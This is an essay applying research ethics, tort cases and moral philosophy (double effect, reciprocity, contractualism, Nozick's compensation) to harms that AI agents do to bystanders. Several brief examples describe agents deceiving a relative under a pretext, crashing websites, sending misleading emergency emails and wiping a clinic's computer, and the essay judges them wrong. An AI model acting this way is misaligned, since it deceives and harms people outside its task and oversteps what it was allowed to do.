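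1. Research uses its participants as a means of getting results.
2. Using people in a way that risks serious harm to them is very hard to justify without their consent.
3. Research may endanger bystanders, but it does not use them, so any harm to them is a side effect.
4. Harm done as a side effect is easier to justify than harm done by using someone.
5. So researchers need bystanders' consent less often than they need participants' consent.

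The second premise is a version of the means principle. It is closely related to the doctrine of double effect, which holds roughly that harm is harder to justify as a means to an end than as a side effect (Nye 2013, *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*). A rough test for whether a harm is a side effect is whether the plan would have worked just as well if the person who might suffer had been somewhere else. The Zika trial could not happen without volunteers, but it would have gone just as well if every volunteer's partner had spent the year abroad.

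Researchers don't usually want to hurt their participants either. If the principle covered only intended harm, it would protect neither a bystander nor a participant whose liver is damaged in a drug trial. The philosopher Warren Quinn avoided this problem by asking whether someone intends to involve the victim in a way that leads to the harm, as researchers do when they have a participant swallow the drug.

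It is less obvious why it should matter whether someone is harmed as a side effect or by being used, since the illness is just as bad either way. One answer is that a volunteer who refuses withholds the use of their own body, which the researchers were never entitled to. A bystander with the same power to refuse could stop the researchers from doing something they could have done with their own resources and willing volunteers if the bystander had never existed. This is a reason not to give every bystander a veto, though bystanders' safety still matters.

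Some philosophers deny that a person's intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. The test above mostly avoids that dispute because it depends on what the plan requires. This makes it easier to apply to AI agents, since one can ask whether an agent's plan required the person it harmed without settling whether software has intentions.

Harm done as a side effect must still be proportionate, so the good must be large enough to outweigh it, and there must be no reasonable, safer way to achieve that good. The Tuskegee researchers could have observed the men even if none of the wives had caught syphilis, so the wives' infections were a side effect, but they were still indefensible. Consent is not always enough for the people research does use, either. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* argues that payment and consent together cannot justify exposing someone to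 a serious health risk.

### The case for equal protection

American rules set no specific limit on the risks a trial may impose on bystanders. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, reports an objection from Holly Fernandez Lynch, who sat on the Zika panel. She pointed out that participants and bystanders are moral equals, which is hard to reconcile with giving bystanders so much less protection.

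Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson raised a related concern in 2015 about experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. These experiments may have no human subjects, but an escaped virus could kill people all over the world. They argued that principles written for research on human subjects should apply here too. However, they stressed two principles that Walen and Frowe could also accept: the research must promise results that are good for society and unobtainable in any other way, and its risks must be proportionate to its benefits.

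A more radical approach removes the distinction. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* proposes that a research subject is anyone whose interests a study's interventions may compromise. On that definition, the pregnant partner of a volunteer in a Zika study would be a subject. If every subject had to consent, researchers would need the agreement of everyone the volunteer might infect.

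Steel argues that requiring consent from everyone a trial affects would make research impossible. Nearly every trial affects outsiders somehow, if only by making it harder to park near the clinic, and a single refusal would stop it. He also doubts that people have a general right to refuse risks. Suppose driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour downstairs. If the pedestrians and the neighbour all had a right to refuse, neither option would be permissible.

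Steel's argument against a general veto is good, but its examples involve tiny risks, so it doesn't show that a trial may impose large ones. Moral equality also requires only that the same illness count equally whoever catches it, and a trial can meet that requirement while needing one person's permission and not another's.

The objection still has some force, because consent is only one of the protections that participants get. Researchers tell them the dangers, exclude those at highest risk, monitor them and treat them early. A volunteer's partner may get none of this, so the same exposure is likely to do the partner more harm. This is a reason to set a lower ceiling for bystanders, even if Walen and Frowe are right about consent.

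### How much risk is too much

Writers on research ethics have proposed several ceilings for people who have not consented.

| Ceiling | What people may face without consenting | Rises with the benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Almost no added risk | No |
| Daily life | Risks like those of ordinary life | No |
| Minimal | Risks like those of ordinary life or a routine medical examination | No |
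| Reasonable | Risks a careful person would impose, given the benefits and the cost of precautions | Yes |
| Proportionate | Risks that the expected benefits clearly outweigh | Yes |

The Zika panel chose a risk limit near zero. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, defended limiting research risks to those of daily life for children who get no medical benefit from the research. Binik argued that people reasonably accept the dangers of ordinary life as a trade-off between staying safe and living a meaningful life. This at least gives a reason for the comparison. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* objects that comparing research with other risky activities does not explain why the risks of those activities are acceptable.

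Ordinary life is also much more dangerous for some people than for others. The Zika panel noted that volunteers in a region where the virus was already spreading would face less additional risk. If researchers applied the same reasoning to bystanders, they might be allowed to impose the most risk on people who were already in the most danger.

When participants have not consented, American research rules usually allow only "minimal" risk, often defined by comparison with the risks of daily life. Tort law uses the more flexible standard of "reasonable" risk. Fernandez Lynch tentatively preferred the tort standard for both participants and bystanders when neither has consented, because a risk may not be special just because research produces it. The two groups can therefore be protected equally without applying the stricter limit to either.

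Suppose a trial gives each of 1,000 people living near a clinic a one in 100,000 chance of a serious illness. On average, it would cause a hundredth of a case. That risk seems justified if the trial is likely to bring forward a vaccine that prevents 5,000 cases, but not if it only repeats an earlier study. Frowe objects that a ceiling on risk that ignores benefits treats the two trials alike. If the ceiling applies to each person separately, it also ignores how many people are exposed. The same risk to ten million people would cause about a hundred cases, even though each person's risk would be no higher.

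The ceiling should in principle depend on the benefits and on how many people are at risk. But the person estimating the benefits often has something to gain from a high figure, and with Zika nobody could estimate the risks very well either. A near-zero rule is crude but harder to argue around. A sensible compromise might be a low default ceiling that only someone independent of the project could raise. The review that the Zika panel's members proposed could fill that role.

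SACHRP recommended that review boards consider risks to people outside a study only when those risks are more than minimal. It also asked boards to look at how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. For example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of young offenders might directly stigmatise their families. The committee thought a board should consider that risk, but not whether politicians might later use the findings to put such families under surveillance.

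This makes minimal risk a threshold for paying attention, whereas the ceilings in the table limit what researchers may do. A board may review a risk above the threshold and find it acceptable, and even a harm below it can be worth avoiding if doing so takes almost no effort.

### Research without consent

Researchers sometimes use even their participants without asking. Some bioethicists defend this when getting consent is impracticable and the research either infringes none of the participants' rights or infringes a right only slightly and has an expected value to society that outweighs the infringement.

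Researchers arguably infringe nobody's rights if they use old hospital records, with the names removed, to count how many patients had a certain operation. If they have to read the names to match two sets of records, they intrude slightly on the patients' privacy. The study may still be justified if it could improve treatment and most of the patients have moved or died.

An expected refusal does not make consent impracticable. Steel notes that researchers may not carry out a painful and disabling study on people without their consent just because it would be very valuable and nobody would agree to it. The same applies to someone whose AI agent doesn't ask for consent because people would probably refuse. The time and expense of asking are a better excuse, but agents have reduced both. An agent that can find and read 500 people's posts can usually write to them as well, although the request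 may itself be unwelcome, as with Rob Pike's email.

### Crawlers and pretexts

Suppose an agent collects opening times and ticket prices from a small museum's website, and requests so many pages at once that other visitors can't load the site. The slowdown is a side effect, because the agent would have done its job at least as well on a faster server. The other visitors therefore can't veto the crawl, but the agent's operator must still show that the harm was proportionate. That will be difficult if the agent could have spread its requests over an hour, since sparing a user a short wait hardly justifies taking the museum's site offline for an afternoon.

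If the museum had told crawlers to stay out, it has a further complaint, because the crawler is using its server against its wishes. That use is not a side effect, since without the server there would be nothing to crawl. The same visit can therefore use the museum's property and also harm other visitors as a side effect.

Suppose a debt collector's agent wants a debtor's new address. It writes to his sister, posing as an old school friend organising a reunion, and she gives it the address. The debtor is the collector's counterpart, but his sister is a bystander, and the agent has used her. The plan works only if she believes something false and acts on it. She has a complaint even if she loses no money and her reply took thirty seconds, because the lie kept her from deciding whether to help a debt collector.

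Using people is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* says only that it sometimes is. An agent that phones a shop to ask whether a kettle is in stock uses the person who answers, but the shop has a phone partly for such calls and the person can decline to help.

By this test, AI Village used Rob Pike, because its agents needed recipients for their random acts of kindness. American rules count people as research subjects if an investigator obtains information by interacting with them and then studies it. Pike may not fit that definition, since Sage was mainly studying its agents, but he was closer to an unwilling participant than to a passer-by. Adam Binksmith replied that the emails had wasted very little time. That would be a good defence if the harm were a side effect, but because the experiment used Pike, it shows only that the wrong was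 small.

The post attacking Scott Shambaugh was meant to make him look bad, so the damage to his reputation was not a side effect either.

### Profiling from scraped data

A lettings company asks its AI agent to find people in the town who may soon need a flat. The agent reads public posts, infers which couples are about to separate and lists 300 people. The company sends each of them a leaflet about flats for people starting again. One woman on the list, who has never dealt with the company, has not yet told her husband that she is leaving, and he opens her leaflet. It is hard to say whether the company used her or harmed her as a side effect.

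There is a good case that it used her. Facts about her private life were what the company wanted, and without people like her there would have been no list. The company could have dropped any one name without noticing, but researchers could also drop any one volunteer from a large trial, and they still have to ask each of them. The American definition of a research subject, as SACHRP quotes it, supports this view. It includes living people about whom an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". The woman's posts were public, so they may not count as private information. But she had not posted that she was leaving her husband. The agent worked that out, which looks very much like generating private information. The rule doesn't apply to the company, because it was not doing research, but if it had been, she would have had a good claim to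 be a subject.

One can argue that the harm was a side effect, because the company didn't deceive her, make her do anything or take anything she had kept to herself. Similarly, a newspaper reader who infers from two articles that a minister is about to resign has not used the minister. The harm came from the husband's discovery, which was of no use to the company, and the company would have much preferred her to open the leaflet herself.

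That last point doesn't help the company much, because drug researchers need consent even though liver damage is of no use to them. The point about public information is stronger. The means principle protects what belongs to a person, such as their body, labour and property, and it is disputed whether facts about people belong to them in the same way. Some probably do, since most people accept a right to control who learns about one's illnesses or the state of one's marriage. But few would accept that a plumber has a right to stop customers from comparing his reviews. So whether profiling wrongfully uses someone seems to depend on whether they have a claim over what the profile reveals. The woman probably does, so the company needed her consent or a much better reason than letting flats.

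The answer is clearer for people who appear in the data by accident. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* uses the term "by-catch" for people near a participant whom the participant's wearable sensors also pick up. One participant worried that a location tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with the wearer. The friends in the woman's photographs are by-catch too. The lettings agent doesn't need them, so any harm to them is a side effect, and their consent is not required. But it could easily leave their names out of its report, so if it includes them and somebody gets hurt, the harm was not proportionate.

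An agent can also use a relative's information deliberately rather than collect it incidentally. Suppose an insurer's agent is pricing a woman's life insurance and reads her brother's posts about his hereditary illness. She is the insurer's counterpart because she applied for the policy, but her brother didn't apply for anything. The agent uses what he wrote about his illness to decide how much to charge her. SACHRP would treat an insurer's later refusal to cover a study participant's family as too remote for a review board to consider. That seems fair to researchers, who don't publish their results to help insurers turn families away. The same treatment would be too generous to the insurer here, because it ordered the profile so that it could act on it.

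## Shared risk and reasons each person could accept

An agent picked out the woman who received the leaflet, but many of the harms that AI agents do to outsiders will be more like accidents, in which an agent's occasional mistake harms a stranger. Nobody can ask for the stranger's consent in advance, because nobody knows who it will be. The ceilings that research ethicists have proposed limit the size of such risks, but someone who agreed to nothing may still ask why they should bear any risk at all for other people's errands.

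### A veto for everyone

Steel's objection to giving everyone a veto over research also applies to ordinary life. A cook in a block of flats would need permission from everyone upstairs, since a pan of hot oil can set the building alight, and a builder would need it from anyone who might walk under the scaffolding. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, pointed out that people would block one another. You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke affects my health. He called the result "a society of stalemates". People would therefore have to give up most of what they do unless some risks can be justified without consent.

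The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the alternative view that rights protect people only against risks above a certain probability. In the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since there is no lower limit on the size of a harm, it is hard to see where a lower limit on its probability would come from.

Hansson therefore changed the question in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starting from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, and asking what overrides it. He added that the right does not disappear when it is overridden, which leaves open the possibility that people who impose a justified risk still owe something to those they expose.

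### Miss Stone and the cricket club

On 9 August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester, when a ball from the neighbouring cricket ground hit her. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the ball had travelled just under 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top, because the ground sloped, was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two club members of over thirty years called the hit altogether exceptional. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved that about six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. Miss Stone sued the club's committee and members, but not the batsman.

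The players' agreement to face a hard ball had no bearing on Miss Stone's claim, since she wasn't playing. The case depended on the size of the risk. She lost at the trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the House of Lords. Lord Porter held that an activity is negligent only if injury is probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. If a mere possibility were enough, nobody could drive a car without being negligent. He noted, however, that drivers do all they can to avoid a collision, whereas a batsman would be delighted to hit the ball out of the ground.

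Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline, and that a careful person may disregard a risk to others only if it is extremely small. Lord Radcliffe saw nothing unfair in making the club compensate Miss Stone, but he thought negligence law was concerned more with blame than with fairness, and he could not find the club to blame. The club may have shared their unease, since it seems to have let her keep the damages she had won in the Court of Appeal, according to The New Oxford Companion to Law's entry *Bolton v Stone (1951)*.

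A low probability of harm is not always enough to avoid liability. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), the High Court judge read *Bolton* as requiring courts to consider also how serious an accident would be and what could prevent it. A ball had hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye as she walked past a match in Battersea Park, and a lower court had awarded her about £17,000 because the council had put up no warning. The High Court reversed this, partly because anyone on the path could see that grown men were playing cricket and could guess that they were using a hard ball. That reasoning will seldom help people who deploy AI agents, because outsiders usually can't see an agent at work and so can't watch out for it.

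### Risks that people impose on one another

Lord Porter's comparison with driving suggests another reason to accept small risks, since many of the people whom traffic endangers also drive. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built an account of accident law on this idea. In his account, people must bear the ordinary risks they impose on one another, but a victim has a right to compensation for injury from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater than the risks the victim imposes in return and different in kind.

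Two pilots flying near each other create roughly the same danger of collision, so neither owes the other compensation if they collide without negligence. But a pilot whose plane falls on a house owes the owner compensation, because the house didn't endanger the plane. Fletcher drew on a principle of equal security, under which everyone has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

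His account mainly concerns who should pay. He accepted that society may need some people to bear more than their share of risk, and held that they are entitled to damages but not necessarily to have the activity stopped. He also allowed excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. In an American case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated this. A company whose AI agent confuses two people with the same name would find it much harder to plead ignorance, because that is a familiar mistake.

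Fletcher described reciprocity as resting on "a strategy of waiver", in which people who take up a risky activity give up some of their own security. That account is open to all the objections to tacit consent. But reciprocity doesn't need a waiver, because fairness alone can weaken a complaint, as it does for the weekly customer of the five o'clock van.

The account is harder to apply when people do different things. Miss Stone presumably hit no balls towards the club, so on a narrow comparison the risk was nonreciprocal and the club owed her damages. If she rode a bicycle or kept a dog, the risks might count as reciprocal on a broader comparison. Fletcher admitted that deciding which risks are of the same kind is a matter of judgement. Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, would drop the principle because he thinks two other considerations override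 it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Suppose an air ambulance lands to rescue a man and the draught from its rotors breaks his greenhouse. The crew imposed a risk on him that he did not impose on them, but they did so for his benefit, so it would be odd for him to claim compensation from them.

### A system that works to everyone's advantage

Hansson's criterion takes benefits into account from the start. He arrived at it by trying simpler rules and finding their flaws.

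A rule that allows any risk whose benefits outweigh its harms would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as enough people elsewhere gained. A rule that exposes each person only to risks whose benefits to that person outweigh the harms would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the people it passes.

People can get round this by exchanging risks. If everyone may drive, each person faces some danger from the others and gains the freedom to drive. The exchange can also involve different risks and benefits. Someone may live beside a factory whose products they never buy, and buy from a distant factory whose neighbours use products from the first. Hansson therefore asked whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to the advantage of the person exposed.

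Even this is too weak. He imagined a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. Both classes gain, but the terms are unfair. He finally proposed that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He called this preliminary and left open what counts as equitable.

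Under the proposal, anyone who exposes an outsider to a risk must show why that person in particular should face it, even if the risk is small or useful. A cost-benefit analysis does not require this. But a lot depends on how broadly the system is defined. A company could excuse nearly any risk it chose to add by saying that its agents belong to the modern economy, which benefits almost everybody. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the system is still fair to the person exposed once it includes the new risk.

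### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Applbaum held that justifying a burden means giving each person who bears it reasons that she would accept if she were reasonable. T. M. Scanlon proposed a closely related test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998): an act is wrong if every set of general rules that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Both are forms of contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules that people could justify to one another.

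Neither test depends on what anyone has actually agreed to. Refusing out of spite does not give a neighbour a reasonable objection, and a desperate person who accepts a bad deal may have had excellent grounds for rejecting it. So contractualists offer a reason why the act may be permissible even without a waiver.

Scanlon's test compares the strongest objection any person would have to a proposed rule with the strongest objection anyone would have to the alternatives. It compares one individual's objection with another's, so trivial gains to many people do not add up to one weighty reason. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure an objection by the risk a person faces beforehand or by the injury they actually suffer.

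Suppose a man gains nothing from road traffic. He never travels and, implausibly, never eats or uses anything that came by road. If we weigh objections before anyone knows who will be hurt, his objection to a rule that permits careful driving is that it gives him a tiny chance of serious injury. A nurse who couldn't get to work if driving were banned would have a stronger objection to the ban, so the man can't reasonably reject the rule, even though he gets nothing out of it. He could reject a rule that let people race down his street for fun or put off repairing their brakes to save a little money.

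Under Hansson's criterion, taken literally, nobody may expose this man to traffic, because the system doesn't work to his advantage. Under Fletcher's account, people may drive past him but must pay if they hit him. The contractualist answer seems the most plausible of the three about what people may do, but it leaves open whether a driver who injures him should pay.

Applbaum thought his test was demanding. A reasonable person might accept a harm if banning it would defeat the ban's own purpose, or if lifting the ban would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But he concluded that lawyers, politicians and others who act against people for a client are seldom in either situation. An AI agent that damages outsiders to save its user a few pounds isn't either, because it leaves the outsiders worse off.

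### Whether this is cost-benefit analysis after all

In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Fried (2012) doubted that anyone has found a real alternative to weighing total costs against total benefits. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so if imposing risk were enough to make an act wrong, nearly every act would be wrong. Something else must separate acceptable risks from the rest, and philosophers usually use words such as "reasonable" or "undue" to draw the line. But deciding whether a precaution is reasonable requires comparing the danger with the value of the activity and the cost of making it safer. Fried found this kind of comparison in Scanlon, who judges precautions by weighing serious harms to some people against benefits to others.

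Fried conceded that contractualism can give a reason to prefer one scheme of regulation to another, for example because one spreads risks more fairly. She still expected every plausible scheme to add up gains and losses across people in some way. Her objection hardly affects Fletcher's claim about compensation, because she set aside the question of who should pay. But it does show how little Fletcher says about which risks to forbid.

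The best reply is that one can weigh reasons without simply adding them. Suppose an agent saves each of a million users £1 a year and costs each of 1,000 outsiders £500. The users gain £1 million in total and the outsiders lose £500,000, so a plain sum favours the agent. But each outsider could reasonably reject a rule allowing this, because it costs them £500 and no user would lose more than £1 without it.

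Fried could answer that a sum that gives extra weight to large losses would also protect the outsiders. She counts such weighted sums as aggregation, though she calls her usage somewhat unconventional. Theorists of accident law are still having a similar argument. Keating, in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), wanted the law to focus on sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. Slavny, in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* (2024), replied to a later book by Keating that some theories that judge acts by their consequences can accept at least part of his view.

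It is also hard to ignore the total number of deaths completely. Hansson described a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would be expected to kill about ten people instead of one. Hansson argued that a rational person might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman, but many people would think ten deaths too many, which rather supports Fried.

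So she seems right that the number of people affected must count for something. But when everyone bears the same risk and gets the same benefit, it makes little difference whether we add up gains and losses or compare people one by one. The two methods give different answers when some people get the benefit and others bear the risk, as outsiders to an AI agent's work usually do.

### One mistake in ten thousand

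Suppose a company offers an AI agent that deals with suspicious card payments. It traces each payment to a person and reports that person to their bank. One report in 10,000 names the wrong person, whose bank then freezes their account for a month, so that they can't pay the rent. A user who sends a single report will almost certainly hurt nobody. But if users send a million reports, the expected number of victims is the number of reports multiplied by the chance of a mistake:

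1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

If the mistakes are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Fried made the same general point about vaccines and parole, where a rule covers so many cases that even a very unlikely harm is bound to happen to someone.

The risk to each outsider depends on how the mistakes are distributed as well as on the total. If the mistakes fall evenly on ten million people, each has a one in 100,000 chance of losing access to their money. If they all fall on 10,000 people with very common names, each has a one in 100 chance. The total is the same in both cases, but those 10,000 people have a far stronger objection.

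The company may also fail to notice the damage. Hansson gave the example of a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. The chemical causes five extra cases, which nobody can distinguish from ordinary variation. If banks already freeze several thousand accounts by mistake, another 100 could easily go unnoticed.

### People with no agent of their own

Suppose one of the 100 is a retired bus driver with a common name and no AI agent. On Fletcher's account, she has a good claim to compensation because she sends no automated reports about other people. A user of the same agent who suffered the same mistake would have a weaker claim, because that user had exposed other people to the same risk.

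If most of the town used such agents, the bus driver would face more reports than before and still send none. Her claim could nonetheless come to look weaker, because people might begin to treat a frozen account as an ordinary hazard of life. Fletcher raised a similar question about crop dusting, wondering whether everyone has to take it up before its risks count as reciprocal, or only half the community. He was tempted to say that a risk is always nonreciprocal for people who don't take part in the activity, and that seems right in her case. He also discussed a Californian decision in which the court stressed that bystanders injured by defective cars cannot protect themselves against the defect, and the bus driver is just as unable to protect herself.

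Under Hansson's criterion, the company would have to show that she gets a fair share of the advantages. Quicker reports might reduce fraud, and her bank might pass on the savings. The company would need evidence of this, and a few pence off her bank charges might still not be a fair return for the risk of a month without money. Being free to get an agent too, which the company might also cite, doesn't benefit her until she gets one, and her own agent would not stop other people's agents from naming her.

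A contractualist would compare the alternatives. Suppose the company could spend £200,000 on an identity check that catches nine in ten mistakes. The bus driver could reasonably reject any rule that let the company skip the check, because it would cost only 20p a report. Even with the check, a million reports would still produce about ten victims. Whether she could also reject a rule that allowed the agent with the check depends on what users would lose if the agent were banned. Some of them may be trying to recover a month's rent that was stolen, and their objection to a ban would be about as serious as her objection to the agent. If the agent only saves them a phone call, her objection is stronger.

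### The single act and the whole deployment

A user could say that they only have to justify one report, while the bus driver might want the company to justify all one million. Comparing expected benefit with expected harm doesn't settle this, because the ratio is the same either way. Suppose a report is worth £30 to the user and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing someone's account, which does £5,000 of harm. The expected harm is 50p for one report and £500,000 for a million, and the benefit is sixty times greater in both cases.

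Scale changes which precautions make sense. No user would spend £200,000 on an identity check that reduced the expected harm of their one report by 45p. Across the whole deployment, the same check would prevent about 90 frozen accounts, or £450,000 of harm. The check would seem too expensive to anyone who looked only at single reports, so the company must justify the deployment. It is in much the same position as the cricket club, which could have raised the fence, whereas the batsman could only have hit the ball less hard.

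The number of incidents also matters in law. The High Court contrasted *Bolton* with *Miller v Jackson* (1977), in which balls repeatedly landed on the houses and gardens beside a ground. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane found the club negligent each time a ball did damage, because the incidents formed a series and were certain to continue. At the rate of six balls in 38 years, 10,000 grounds like Miss Stone's would send about 1,600 balls into the road every year. No club runs that many grounds, but one company can easily run an agent for a million people, so a small risk per user could still produce a series of incidents.

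Looking at single acts also hides the danger that many mistakes will happen together. Suppose the agent normally misidentifies nobody, but there is a one in 100 chance that a faulty update will make it misidentify 10,000 people. The expected number of victims is still 100, and the average chance of a mistake is still one in 10,000 per report. But the company will now probably harm nobody, though it may harm 10,000 people in a week. It could limit that danger by trying each update on a small number of reports first, which no individual user can do.

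A company could abuse the wider view by choosing what to count as the deployment. If the reporting feature comes with a popular assistant that also books trains and pays bills, the benefits of the whole package may seem to easily justify 100 frozen accounts. Hansson noticed a similar problem in safety regulation, where protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority depending on whether officials group it with other radiation problems or with other workplace hazards. A sensible rule would require the company to justify separately any part it could change separately. In this case, the company could make the agent check names before reporting anyone, and users could still book trains as before.

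None of this excuses the user. Someone who knows how often the agent makes mistakes and lets it report people over a disputed 40p imposes an expected harm of 50p on strangers for a smaller gain.

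## Necessity, compensation and buying consent

A user who has an agent report strangers over 40p has very little at stake. The legal defence of necessity sometimes allows people with much more at stake to use or damage a stranger's property without anyone's consent, but they usually have to pay for the damage.

### The cabin and the dock

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) imagined that an unexpected blizzard traps a backpacker in the mountains. The backpacker finds a locked cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was surely justified but had still infringed the owner's rights.

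He took this use of "infringe" from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Anyone who acts against a right infringes it, and anyone who does so wrongly also violates it. The backpacker infringes the owner's rights without violating them, whereas a vandal who broke the same window for fun would also violate them.

Feinberg held that the owner still has a right even when the backpacker may act against it, because the backpacker ought to pay for the window, the food and the furniture. If the blizzard had cancelled the owner's rights, this debt would be hard to explain.

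The Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a real case of this kind in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. When the crew finished at about ten that evening, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and they could not get a tug. They kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night, and a jury put the damage at $500.

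The court found that the crew had shown good judgement, and that leaving the dock would have been highly imprudent. It still made the company that owned the ship pay, because the company had "prudently and advisedly availed itself of the plaintiffs' property" to save a more valuable ship. If the storm had disabled a passing ship and thrown it against the dock, that ship's owner would have owed nothing. The judges compared the company to a starving man who takes food. They said that theologians do not think him guilty, but that he should pay for the food once he can.

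Two judges dissented because they thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it takes the risk that a storm will trap a ship there. This is quite a good version of the consent defence, since the dock owners did business with ships and could have charged for the risk. But the cabin's owner had no dealings with the backpacker, so even if the dissenters were right about the dock, their argument would not cancel a debt to a bystander.

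Another explanation of the debt is that the company gained at the dock owners' expense and should hand back the gain. On this view, the company could owe the payment without having infringed anyone's right. But if the ship had battered the dock all night and then sunk anyway, the company would have gained nothing, and it would still seem fair for it to pay for the dock, which favours Feinberg's explanation.

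### Why an errand is seldom an emergency

Necessity normally requires a serious and immediate danger, no reasonable safer way out, and a harm clearly smaller than the one it prevents. The defence is much weaker for people who created the danger themselves. It does not cover the five o'clock delivery, because paying more for a later slot is not a danger, and neither is missing a sale or a concert ticket.

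A deadline can make an errand feel like an emergency. If an agent leaves a visa application until the last hour and then crashes the consulate's website with too many requests, its user may be desperate, but better planning would have avoided the problem. Similarly, the agent that sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" was trying to correct its own mistaken orders.

If a monitoring agent in an elderly man's home detects that he has collapsed, and the ambulance is an hour away, the agent may certainly phone his neighbour at three in the morning. A company has a weaker case if its security agent wipes a clinic's computer that an attacker has hijacked. The company could usually disconnect its own network instead, and the clinic may need the files to treat patients. Even if wiping the computer were the only way to prevent something much worse, the company would still owe the clinic compensation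 for the files.

Another reason to keep the defence narrow is that it can take away the owner's right to refuse. The Minnesota judges discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a storm forced a boat to tie up at a private dock on Lake Champlain. The dock owner's representative untied it, and the Vermont court made the owner pay for the resulting injuries. In Hohfeld's terms, the people on the boat had both a liberty to use the dock and a claim that its owner not cast them off. Nobody should have a similar claim against a website that blocks an agent shopping for kettles.

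### Nozick's independents

Whereas the backpacker needed something from a stranger, Robert Nozick considered people who only want an organisation to leave them alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a land without a government, where people pay private associations to protect them and settle their disputes. One association comes to dominate the territory, but a few people, whom he called independents, never join it and prefer to enforce their own rights.

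An independent who thinks a client of the association robbed him might punish the wrong person, or punish the right one too harshly. The association therefore forbids independents to use unreliable methods against its clients. Its clients' consent cannot justify this, because the independents did not consent. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought that the risk of open conflict, or just the fear of it, made the prohibition morally necessary, but that the association then owed the independents compensation.

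Under Robert Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid someone to do something that only might harm others must make up for any disadvantage the ban causes that person. For example, a community might forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, although he might never have had an accident. Driving is a normal part of life there, so the people who are now safer should help with the cost of his taxis. They would owe him nothing for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on strangers. The protective association can compensate independents, the people who haven't joined it, by protecting them against its own clients.

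Suppose an online auction admits only certified AI agents, because a faulty one might disrupt the bidding. A stallholder who has used his own simple program for years cannot afford a certificate. On Nozick's principle, the auction may exclude the program but should give the stallholder another way to trade, such as free use of a certified agent.

### Why payment does not permit everything

The principle of compensation protects outsiders when others restrain them, but it does not cover what people may do to outsiders. Nozick also asked why people may not do whatever they like to outsiders as long as they pay for the damage.

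Nozick argued that a society may forbid some harmful acts altogether, even if victims would be fully compensated, mainly because allowing them would make people afraid. If anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay full compensation, people would dread being attacked even though they knew the money would come. An attacker could compensate the person whose arm he broke, but not all the others who had worried that they would be next. No single attacker caused that fear, so none would be liable for it. Few people dread finding a scratch on their car, so fear gives much less reason to forbid everything that might cause one.

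Another reason was that full compensation only leaves victims as well off as they were before, so the person who harms them keeps all of the net gain. If the victims could refuse, they could ask for a share. A neighbour who loses £15 worth of sleep and receives £15 is no better off than if the van had never come, however much the van's customer saved.

Nozick too was willing to allow some harms without consent if the victims were compensated. He had in mind cases where nobody can identify the victims beforehand, or where asking them would cost more than the activity is worth, provided the harms do not cause general fear. Many accidents involving AI agents would fit, such as the mistake that froze the retired bus driver's account. But if such mistakes became common, and people began to keep a month's rent in cash in case their own accounts were frozen, compensating the victims would no longer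 be enough.

Nozick's treatment of independents may seem open to his own objection, since the association decides what to pay them and gives them no share of what its clients gain. He answered that someone who is paid only to stop endangering others is not really selling them anything, because those others would have been at least as well off if that person had never existed. This is a reasonable answer to give a dangerous neighbour, but it would be a bad one to give the neighbours woken at five, because they endangered nobody.

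### Property rules and liability rules

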